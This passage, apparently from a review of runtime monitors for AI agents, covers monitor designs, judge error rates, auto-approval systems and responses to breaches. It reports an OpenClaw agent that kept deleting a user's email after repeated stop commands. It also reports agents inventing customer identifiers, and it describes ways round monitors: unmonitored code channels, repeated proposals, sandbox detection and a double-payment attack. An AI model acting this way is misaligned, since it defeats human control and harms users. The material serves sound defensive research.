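| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% |
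| GPT-5, retail | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% |

A correctly built gate should achieve 100% conformance on rules about earlier calls, so the safe success rates are more informative. Agent-C roughly doubled them for the small open model, which broke rules in most tasks without Agent-C. For the two stronger models, they rose by between 1.5 and 4.8 percentage points.

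Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which the user pursues a forbidden goal for each of the two settings, retail and airline. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user wanted in 29.4% of the retail tasks and 11.8% of the airline tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task.

With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec's conformance was only 84.1% on retail tasks and 79.3% on airline tasks, although its safe success rate on the airline tasks was slightly higher than Agent-C's (38.7% against 35.8%). Kamath and colleagues say that systems like AgentSpec cannot express rules about the data behind the tools. But an AgentSpec predicate is ordinary Python and could in principle query a database too, so the difference may partly reflect how the researchers wrote AgentSpec's rules.

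On retail tasks, the smaller model Qwen3-8B had a safe success rate of 42.1% when it could go back and rewrite part of a call, compared with 36.5% when it was prompted again. Rewriting also reduced the output text by up to 54%. Ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guardrail.

### Which rules need checking during the run?

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that a rule whose violation depends on earlier steps can only be enforced at run time. One of their examples is an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company, which may leak data.

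They write a policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ)

which gives the probability that the proposed action *s* would violate the policy. *A* is the agent's identity, *P* the path it has taken so far, and Σ a record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. Ordinary access control considers only *A* and the type of action. It can remove the database tool or the email tool, but cannot forbid just the combination. Instructions in a prompt do not evaluate the function at all and only make some paths less likely.

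The claim is too strong as stated. Removing the email tool prevents emails after a database read by preventing all emails. In Ray's terms, this is sound but not transparent. If developers have fixed the workflow in advance, a program like AgentProof can also check the order of steps before the agent starts. The claim holds when the agent chooses its steps as it runs and the deployer wants to keep the harmless combinations.

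Some rules need no check at each step. Three of Kaptein and colleagues' eight sample policies depend only on the agent and can be evaluated before a task begins. One of these requires every agent to have a documented purpose and owner. Another restricts an agent to certain hours, but it needs another check later because a task that starts just before those hours end may run past them.

For the other five policies, the monitor can keep a short summary of the path instead of the path itself. This summary might include the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, whether anyone has given approval, and how many steps the agent has taken. Updating it takes the same amount of time no matter how long the agent has been running. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how well such a system works in practice.

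### When a monitor's guarantee holds

All these results assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced checking, where no action can run without the monitor's approval, from voluntary checking, where the agent calls the monitor and may skip the call. If a company uses another firm's agent and receives only its logs, it can detect violations afterwards but cannot prevent them.

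Complete coverage is hard because there can be many ways to do the same thing. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way of sending one, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that can run code can create new ways, such as a function that sends email without using the email tool that the monitor checks. Kaptein and colleagues concede that enforced checking depends on the agent staying inside the governed environment, and they leave open how to guarantee this for agents that can write code.

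A deployer can make the monitor harder to bypass by running the agent's code in a sandbox whose only network connection goes through the monitor, and by storing passwords and tokens where the agent cannot read them. PocketOS's agent could delete the volume because it had both a command line and a file containing a token.

The agent must also be unable to alter the monitor. Schneider requires that the program be unable to write to the variables that hold the monitor's state. If a coding agent can edit any file in a project, the monitor's rules and running totals should therefore be stored outside that project. A filter that saves time by passing only some actions to the monitor needs the same protection. Kaptein and colleagues suggest recording a cryptographic fingerprint of each agent's definition at registration and checking the definition against it at the start of every task. This reveals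 changes to the agent's prompt or tools since registration, but not changes the agent makes during the task.

Finally, the monitor needs accurate facts. P2 depends on a clock that the agent cannot set, because otherwise the agent could claim that a new day had begun. Agent-C's database lookups assume that no other program changes the data while the agent is working. If an order's owner changes between the lookup and the call, the verdict may be out of date.

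Some of the facts a monitor needs come from other agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank that must keep its advisers and traders from sharing information. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so a monitor that follows only one may detect no violation. To enforce the separation, the bank needs a shared record of which agents have accessed which data, and every agent's monitor must check it.

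## How reliable is a monitor when the rule depends on meaning?

Ray's theorem about gates holds only if the answers to the predicates are correct. For predicates that depend on meaning, such as "contains personal data", "is destructive" or "the user agreed to this", a monitor needs a *judge*, usually another language model, which estimates the answer and is sometimes wrong.

### Misses and false blocks

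A judge typically gives each action a score, and the monitor blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold θ. As Ray defines them, the two error rates are:

miss rate = P(score < θ | the action is forbidden)

false-block rate = P(score ≥ θ | the action is permitted)

Suppose a judge for P1, the rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, gives a score of 0.6 to two emails. One hints at a customer's illness, and the other quotes a press release. A threshold of 0.6 or lower blocks both emails, and a higher one lets both through. Moving the threshold therefore trades missed violations for wrongly blocked emails, or the reverse. Plotting the share of violations blocked against the share of harmless emails blocked, for every threshold, gives a trade-off curve called an ROC curve.

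Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to define the best possible curve. For each miss rate a deployer will tolerate, the curve gives the lowest false-block rate that any method could achieve with the same information. Combining several judges cannot beat this curve unless they add new information.

Forbidden actions are usually rare, so even a low false-block rate can produce more false blocks than correct ones. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are forbidden, and the judge has a 5% miss rate and a 10% false-block rate. On average, the monitor blocks 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 forbidden actions and 990 × 0.10 = 99 permitted ones, so about 91% of its blocks are mistakes.

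Misses add up when an agent keeps attempting forbidden actions. If all of 20 independent steps are violations, a judge with a 5% miss rate lets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. If only a share *q* of *H* steps are violations and the miss rate is β, Ray's formula is

1 − (1 − *q*β)<sup>*H*</sup>

With *q* = 1%, the risk over 20 steps is about 1%. Real errors are rarely independent, because a judge that misunderstands one kind of action is likely to misunderstand it every time.

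### Ray's test of 23 judges

In July 2026, Ray compared 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The judges saw only the instructions, without tool calls or context, so the test is narrower than a monitor's actual work.

Ray measured how well each judge separated the two groups, using the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen attacker's goal a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary task. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1. The judges ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better.

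A deployer cannot tell from this measure how many errors to expect at a particular threshold. Ray therefore recommends stating a target for both errors, such as at most 5% misses and at most 10% false blocks.

To choose a threshold, Ray used a method called conformal calibration. In its standard form, the deployer collects *n* known violations and picks the highest threshold at which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ δ

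where *k* is the number of those violations the judge misses and δ is the target miss rate. The extra 1 in the numerator is a precaution that counts the next, unseen violation as a miss. If no threshold satisfies the condition, the monitor has to block everything.

With a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items. With a 5% target, all 23 judges blocked everything.

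The small number of examples explains much of this. Ray repeatedly split the items in half, which left 17 or 18 violations for setting each threshold. Even with no misses, the formula gives at least 1/19, or 5.3%, so a perfect judge would also have had to block everything at the 5% target. Meeting that target takes at least 19 known violations, so the 5% result doesn't show that the judges were useless. At the 10% target, a single miss would give at least 2/19, or 10.5%. The threshold therefore had to be low enough to catch the lowest-scoring violation, and most harmless items scored at least as high.

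Limiting the risk over a whole run takes many more known violations than limiting it at a single step. Ray's basic method divides the target by the number of steps, so a 5% limit over 20 steps becomes 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 known violations. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division, but then someone has to label whole runs.

### What the calibration guarantee assumes

The guarantee assumes that the violations used for calibration and those that occur later are *exchangeable*, as if they had been shuffled together and dealt into two piles. If a deployer calibrates a judge on emails containing bank details, the guarantee does not cover emails containing diagnoses. Manipulated input can also void the guarantee by making a forbidden action look harmless to the judge.

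Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with a miss rate above the target. The per-step guarantee also can't be used to predict how much work the agent will complete, since the agent may try something else when blocked.

### Judging actions on a computer screen

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested judges on agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. The researchers added entries from other websites to the browser's history. Deleting the entire history fulfils the request but also destroys those other entries. To catch this, a judge has to compare what the action will affect with what the user asked for.

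For each of 324 proposed actions, the judges received the action, the user's instruction, a screenshot and a text description of the screen's elements. They labelled the action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe. Human annotators had labelled the same actions.

| Judge | All labels correct | Share of "unsafe" labels that were right | Share of unsafe actions labelled "unsafe" |
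|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 84% | about 69% |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | 65% | about 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 77% | 48% |
| DeAction, a guardrail using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 82% | 21% |

The last column overstates how many unsafe actions would get through, because the monitor also blocks actions that the judge labels as unrelated.

DeAction had reached 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers built, but dropped to 58% here, so an error rate measured on one set of actions may be a poor guide to the error rate on another. No judge correctly labelled more than 57% of the 58 actions from tasks that the researchers had modified to contain a hidden hazard, like the extra history entries.

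Using Gemini to monitor an agent made little difference on 45 modified tasks. The agent completed 28 safely with or without the monitor, while unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 with it. Newer models are now available, so current monitors may do better.

### Error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for permission before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode that gives most of these decisions to a judge. Exact rules first allow file searches and other tools that cannot change anything, as well as edits to files inside the project. The judge examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

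The judge first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

| | False blocks: 10,000 real actions | Misses: 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authority | Misses: 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

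The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false blocks but increases misses. In the earlier example with 10 forbidden actions in 1,000, the first stage alone would catch 9.3 forbidden actions and block 84 permitted ones. Both stages together would catch 8.3 forbidden actions and block 4 permitted ones. The 17% miss rate for the two stages together is uncertain because it was measured on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

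In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not authorised a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. Trained judges have similar trouble. *StepGuard* (2026), a study of one such judge, attributed 17.5% of 268 misses to errors about authorisation or privacy and another 17.5% to risks that build up over several steps.

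Auto mode's judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the tools' outputs. This prevents the agent from talking the judge into approving an action, but the judge also cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's identifier or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, the judge did worse on the actions that exceeded the user's authority when it could also read the explanations and outputs, even though extra information can, in theory, only help an ideal judge.

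### How much the miss rate depends on the test

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans. Several tests of it have now measured how often its judge misses a dangerous action:

| Dangerous actions | Misses |
|---|---|
| Real actions that exceeded the user's authority (March) | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks (March) | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous server administration tasks (April) | 70.3% |
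| Dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers (August) | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (August) | 7% |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure. Its 128 requests made the user's aim clear but not the permitted scope, which the judge tends to get wrong. The judge also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions. The overall miss rate was even higher, at 81.0%, because 36.8% of the actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the judge never examines. When a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file.

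The human comparison comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, where they might have had more reason to be careful. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so it doesn't measure false blocks.

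Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks designed to get past the judge. Anthropic then gave the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved judge caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

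*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar OpenAI system for Codex. Codex can act freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. In one illustration based on internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewing agent refused 7.

The judge approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% were false blocks if the users were always right, but some may have corrected a user's mistake. The judge missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its authority. It missed 0.7% of planted instructions to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. It missed 9.8% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the additional misses not serious enough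 to block. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so these figures can't show which judge is better.

### Giving the judge better evidence

Sometimes a judge errs because it cannot read the information it needs. The command `make clean && make` usually deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A project file called the Makefile determines what the command deletes, and a faulty Makefile could cause it to delete the source code too.

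*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem with 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and command, but in one the command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Existing judges, which read only text, could hardly tell the tasks apart. One judge blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe ones. Auto mode, which the researchers ran with an OpenAI model as its judge, blocked 3.9% of each.

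Their own system, Caper, runs the command before the judge decides. It first saves a snapshot of a container, an isolated environment without network access, and then runs the command there. The judge reads a short report of what changed. If the judge approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

| What the judge sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks with a false block |
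|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any judge, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them but didn't reduce false blocks. Under Ray's theory, the observed effects are new information, which makes a better trade-off possible. Moving the threshold could not have improved the trade-off, because most of the judges had almost no information to distinguish the two tasks in a pair.

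The method works only for effects that Caper can undo, so Caper cannot send an email or transfer money as a trial. A malicious program could also detect the container and behave well until the real run. Neither benchmark that Wu and colleagues used contains such an attack.

### Exact rules, judges or both?

Exact rules alone can work well when the tools are known and the conditions are precise. On a customer service benchmark, *LEANGUARD* let through no call that its policy denied. Agents that received an explanation for each blocked call completed 70.9% of their tasks, compared with 72.7% without the guard, a difference that could be due to chance. But the system cannot determine what a shell command will do, so it blocks shell commands, which would make it impractical for most coding agents.

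Many rules also depend on content. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in instruction files for Claude Code. By a classifier's estimate, Claude Code's built-in permission rules could enforce only 16.6% of these security rules, and human annotators' labels suggest a lower figure. For example, permission rules can block a command or a file path, but they cannot enforce "never commit secrets" because they don't inspect what a file contains. A more expressive policy language could enforce more of the security rules, but it would still need a way to recognise a secret.

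Relying only on judges covers far more cases but gives up certainty even where it is available. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their system sacrifices "determinism for expressivity" and do not expect it to provide firm guarantees. For P2, the daily cap on transfers, a program can add up the amounts exactly, so there is no reason to accept a 5% miss rate.

It is best to use exact rules wherever they can express the prohibition and a judge for the rest. This also reduces false blocks. Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 emails, of which 950 go to approved recipients and 10 of the other 50 contain personal data. P1 permits every email to an approved recipient, so the judge needs to examine only the other 50. With the same error rates as before, on average it still catches 9.5 breaches but blocks only 4 harmless emails, compared with 99 if it examined all 1,000.

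An exact rule should exempt an action from the judge only if the action is permitted whatever it means. P1's list of recipients meets this standard, but Ji and colleagues found that auto mode's exemption for edits inside the project does not, because an edit can do the same damage as a command. Auto mode does set aside users' rules that allow broad categories of commands, such as any Python program, because these would let dangerous commands skip the judge.

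A prohibition may also be less exact than it sounds. Anthropic has added "hard denies" to auto mode, which are actions its judge may never approve, even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the company. For these actions, the judge no longer has to decide whether the user consented, the question that caused most of the misses Anthropic examined. But it still has to recognise that an action would send out a secret.

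Where a judge is necessary, the deployer must decide which error is worse. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares two models that decide which permissions an agent needs for a task. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for this purpose, withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Claude Haiku did so in 11%. If the deployer needs no more than 84% of tasks to run without human help, RoBERTa-large leaves the agent with fewer risky permissions. Only Haiku can exceed 84%, but with more risk.

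If a single miss would be intolerable, a stricter exact rule is safer than any threshold. The deployer of the email assistant could forbid all emails to unapproved recipients, whatever they contain. Anthropic similarly argues for limiting what an agent can reach, since "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate". But its engineers add that many of their most surprising security failures occurred in those access limits, so a deployer has to test them too.

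## What should happen when a monitor finds a breach?

A monitor usually catches a forbidden action when the agent requests it, and can then block it. But it misses some, and these breaches may be found only after the tool has run. The best response depends on whether the action has taken effect and on how the agent is likely to react.

Suppose an assistant has sent a supplier $600 today under a daily cap of $1,000, and now requests another transfer of $500. The monitor has four possible responses before the transfer runs and one afterwards:

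| Response | What happens to the $500 transfer |
|---|---|
| Refuse and continue | No money moves, and the assistant chooses another step |
| Substitute a permitted action | The supplier gets $400 |
| Ask a person | The transfer waits for an answer |
| Stop the run | No money moves, and the assistant takes no further steps |
| Undo | The money has left the account, and the monitor tries to get it back |

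### Refusing and letting the agent continue

A refusal works well when the agent can correct the problem itself. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that tried to change a booking before identifying the customer. The monitor refused and gave the reason. The agent then asked for a passport number or an email address and ZIP code, and completed the task safely.

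Such recoveries were rare in their tests. The researchers used 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and a program compares the final database with the correct one. They ran two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, three times on each task in three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs:

- Tool-Calling has no monitor, so every call runs at once.
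- Triad adds a planning step and a verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt. The verifier can reject a call, and the agent can then revise it.
- Triad-Safety also gives the verifier the airline's or shop's rules.

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. But the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all but one setting, where it was 5.3%.

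| Model and tasks | All completed tasks: no monitor, Triad-Safety | Safe success rate: no monitor, Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 23.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 21.5% | 0.0%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 25.3% | 0.7%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 5.5% | 2.6%, 2.9% |

The table doesn't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that "enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate). The rate was already close to zero without a monitor, and Triad-Safety never lowered it. Blocking did not make these agents safe in this study, but the results don't show that it made them worse.

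Most of the unsafe successes involved made-up identifiers. In one run without a monitor, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, and the shop's system accepted this. With GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7% of retail runs contained a violation of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with an interception rate of 94% unless that rate excludes most of these calls. A verifier that reads only text has trouble telling whether an identifier is genuine, so Sah and colleagues propose an exact check that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result.

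They also report a low recovery rate, meaning that few runs completed the task after an intervention. The rate ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on airline tasks to nearly zero in retail, though that model's retail figure rests on only three cases. But these agents usually failed even without an intervention. Among all runs with a verifier, 18.7% of those with a rejection but no tool error succeeded, compared with 21.3% of those with neither. Only 7.7% of runs with both succeeded.

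More attempts would not have helped much. In 28 runs the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs completed its task. After the third rejection, the system let the last proposal through so that the run could continue. That suits an experiment, but in real use it would let an agent get past the monitor by repeating itself. A deployer should stop the run or ask a person after a few rejections for the same reason.

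The "tax" in the paper's title is the extra computation. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as Tool-Calling, though some of the extra tokens were used for the planning step.

Nobody has replicated these results, and Dantas and colleagues give them their lowest certainty rating. The results may not apply to stronger models or to agents that get more help after a refusal. With SOTERIA's verified plans and monitor, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of airline tasks safely.

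### How a refusal changes later behaviour

Ray explains why nobody can predict a monitor's effect from runs without one. Two assistants could behave identically when unmonitored, each requesting a forbidden email as its first step. If a monitor refuses the email, one assistant might end its run, so a single refusal keeps it safe. The other might request a different forbidden action, which the monitor would also have to refuse.

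Recordings of unmonitored runs contain no refusals, so they cannot be used to distinguish two assistants that differ only in how they respond to refusals. The judge's error rates don't help either, because they can be the same for both assistants. Ray proves that no method using only such recordings and the judge's scores can always determine how much intervention will be needed for safety. Replaying old runs against new rules has the same limitation.

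A monitor that takes the agent's reaction into account would block an action when

λ*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ

Here *p* is the probability that the action is forbidden, λ the loss from a breach and *w* the loss from blocking a permitted action. Γ is the expected later loss after blocking minus the expected later loss after allowing. With λ = 100, *p* = 0.1 and *w* = 5, the left side is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. If blocking has no effect on later losses, Γ is zero and the monitor should block. If a refusal would lead the agent to do things that add 8 to the expected later loss, Γ exceeds 5.5 and, under the formula, the monitor should allow the action. In Ray's model the monitor can only allow or block, but a real monitor could also stop the run, which is usually a better response when an agent reacts badly to refusals.

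Using a record of what has already happened also helps a monitor. Ray calculated the lowest cost of intervention in a small model of an agent that may retry after a refusal, with the risk of a breach limited to 5%. The cost was 0.551 for a monitor that used the whole history, 0.863 for one that used only the current score and step, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold.

Ray then reran an agent on AgentDojo with and without a monitor, using two models as judges, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

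| | No monitor | 7B judge | 3B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | – | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks in 949 runs | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Users' tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented more attacks, but mainly because it blocked so many calls. If each attack depended on a single call, a monitor that blocked 78% of calls at random would have reduced 45 successful attacks to about 10. The decrease with the 7B judge could be due to chance.

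In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3B monitor, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the 7B monitor, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a monitor as proof that blocking changes what the agent does, but some of them could be ordinary variation between runs unless the agent is fully deterministic. Either way, a deployer has to test the agent and monitor together.

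Dantas and colleagues suggest why agents may cope badly with blocked calls. A model's training data probably contains few examples of them, so the model is more likely to make mistakes after one. Each mistake can lead to another unfamiliar situation. If the error rate per step is ε, the number of mistakes over *T* steps can then grow in proportion to *T*²ε rather than *T*ε. They present this as a hypothesis that no study in their review has tested.

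### Substituting a permitted action

A monitor can substitute a safer action when that action would achieve most of the same purpose. For example, it can save an email as a draft when the agent tries to send it, or move a file to the trash when the agent tries to delete it permanently. AgentSpec's `invoke_action` lets a rule writer set the substitute in advance, while Agent-C has the model write another call.

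The substitute action must also obey the rules. Ray calls a substitution prefix-safe if replacing the requested action with it never turns an acceptable trace into a bad prefix. Paying the supplier $400 meets this condition because it brings the day's total to exactly $1,000.

But the supplier is still owed $100 and might reject a partial payment. If the monitor doesn't report the change, the assistant may tell the user that it has paid the invoice in full, so the tool's output should state what ran in place of the request. A monitor should not guess at a substitute for a detail that determines whether the action is useful, such as the recipient of an email.

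### Asking a person

A person can supply facts that the rules and the judge lack, such as whether the user wants to delete a folder. Human approval is therefore useful for rare, irreversible actions that could do serious harm. It is a poor choice for frequent decisions because people stop paying attention.

Asking a person to approve a flagged action is not necessarily safer than refusing it. In Anthropic's comparison with auto mode, human testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and about 5% late in the session. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of forbidden actions. If it refuses every flagged action, it stops 95% of them. If it instead asks a person who refuses at the average rate in that test, only 0.95 × 0.136, or about 13%, are stopped. At the late-session rate, the figure falls to about 5%. People may be more careful with their own files, or when the request comes with a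 specific warning.

A person who receives fewer requests can spend more time on each. In OpenAI's illustration, 720 actions needed a decision, and Codex's reviewing agent refused 7 of them. A person could examine those 7 carefully, but probably not all 720.

An approval should cover one exact call, including its arguments, and expire after use. *ACRFence* (2026), a study of agents that restart from a saved state, lists reports of Claude Code running a tool again after the user had approved it. The deployer should also set the monitor to refuse the call if nobody answers. An agent that works overnight can continue with other tasks while it waits.

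### Stopping the run: the OpenClaw incident

Stopping the agent makes sense when it keeps attempting forbidden actions, or when a breach suggests that it has misunderstood its task. In February 2026, an agent kept deleting its user's email after she told it to stop.

The user was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. It had managed a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue then asked it to check a real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told to. The real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation, and Yue believes it lost the instruction to wait when it did.

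Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and the messages. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued to run commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that Yue ended the processes there by hand. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, adds that Yue called relying on a prompt that had worked on the smaller inbox a "rookie mistake".

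OpenClaw did have a stop command that bypassed the model. Tom's Hardware mentions that commenters told Yue the software recognises a plain "stop". None of Yue's messages consisted of that word alone, so the software probably passed them to the model as ordinary text. According to its release notes, OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 added more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". OpenClaw's current documentation lists all three of Yue's messages among them. A message must still match a phrase exactly, apart from details such as punctuation, so "stop deleting my email" would not work.

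A stop therefore must not depend on the model reading, understanding or obeying a message. The software around the model should refuse every further tool call as soon as the user presses a button or enters a fixed command. The user also needs a way to cut off the agent if that software fails. For example, the user could withdraw the agent's access to the email account from any device, without having to reach the computer on which the agent runs.

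A stop button does not guarantee that an agent stops acting. *agent_session_stopped*, a page in Slack's developer documentation, explains that when a user clicks stop, Slack halts the messages the agent is still writing and notifies the developer's app. The app itself has to end the work. If the developer has not programmed it to do so, the agent's tool calls continue after its text stops.

### What a stop has to cover

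Ending the agent's process does not cancel a request that a bank has already received. If the bank's reply never arrives, nobody on the agent's side knows whether the payment went through. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that retrying can create a duplicate payment. It is safer to record the outcome as unknown until the service provides evidence, such as a list of recent transactions.

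A stop also has to reach other agents working on the same task. In OpenClaw, stopping a particular run cancels the agents it started and any agents those started. To cancel unrelated work in the same session, the user has to send the broader command `/stop`. Jobs that an agent has handed to another service, such as a scheduled deletion, have to be cancelled separately because they no longer depend on any agent.

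Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt. If an agent is stopped after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking a new one, the customer is left without a flight. Halting a database migration halfway can damage the data. The deployer should therefore identify the points at which each procedure can safely stop. The agent can stop immediately before a migration starts, but once the migration is running, it may be better to let it finish and prevent anything else from starting.

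After a breach, a fixed program should bring the work to a safe state, because the deployer no longer trusts the model's judgement. That program needs its own credentials. If it shares a token with the agent, revoking the token stops the agent but also prevents the program from unlocking the database or booking the replacement flight.

### Undoing earlier steps

Once a forbidden action has run, the only option left is to reverse its effects. *POLAR* (2026) uses a definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. Deleting a file is reversible if a backup exists, but sending a secret to a stranger is not, because no further action can make the stranger forget it.

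Few agent systems can undo the changes they make. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and state in agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that reverse effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, were even rarer.

*Planarian* (2026) presents a rollback system that covers both local and remote changes. It takes snapshots of the agent's files and running programs. It can't snapshot another company's service, so for each remote change it records a *compensating action* that should reverse the change. If an agent edits a file and creates a calendar entry, a rollback restores the old file and deletes the entry. The system adds 3% overhead when users recover from an agent's mistakes. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a compensating action has to exist and succeed, which isn't guaranteed when, for example, a supplier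 may refuse to return a payment.

Other systems differ in when they work out how to undo a task. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions during workflow planning, and runs them in reverse order if the workflow fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of the actions it has executed, and a separate agent reverses them if a severity measure indicates that the attempted fix has made things worse. Planning the reversal beforehand has a safety advantage, because a monitor can then refuse an action if there is no known way to undo it.

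Restoring an agent to an earlier state can itself cause harm. *ACRFence* describes an attack by a payee called Bob, who controls one of the agent's tools:

1. The agent pays Bob, and the bank records the payment under a reference number that the model has generated.
2. Bob's tool makes the agent crash.
3. The agent's software restores a state saved before the payment.
4. The model requests the payment again, but generates a different reference number.
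5. The bank treats the request as new and pays Bob twice.

An ordinary program would repeat the same reference number, so the bank could recognise the duplicate, but a language model may write the request differently each time. *ACRFence* proposes a defence of the same name, which records irreversible actions outside the saved state. After a restore, the agent either receives the recorded result or continues on what the system treats as a separate branch. None of the 12 agent frameworks the study examined ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Users of Google's ADK reported that rewinding left outdated changes in external services, and users of Cursor reported that undoing one agent's work reverted the work of others.

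After a rollback, the agent's memory has to match the restored environment. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that an agent's notes may still describe changes that the rollback undid, such as the creation of a file. Erasing all the notes would avoid this, but the agent might then repeat its mistake. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context together with its environment and keeps a separate memory of the failed attempt.

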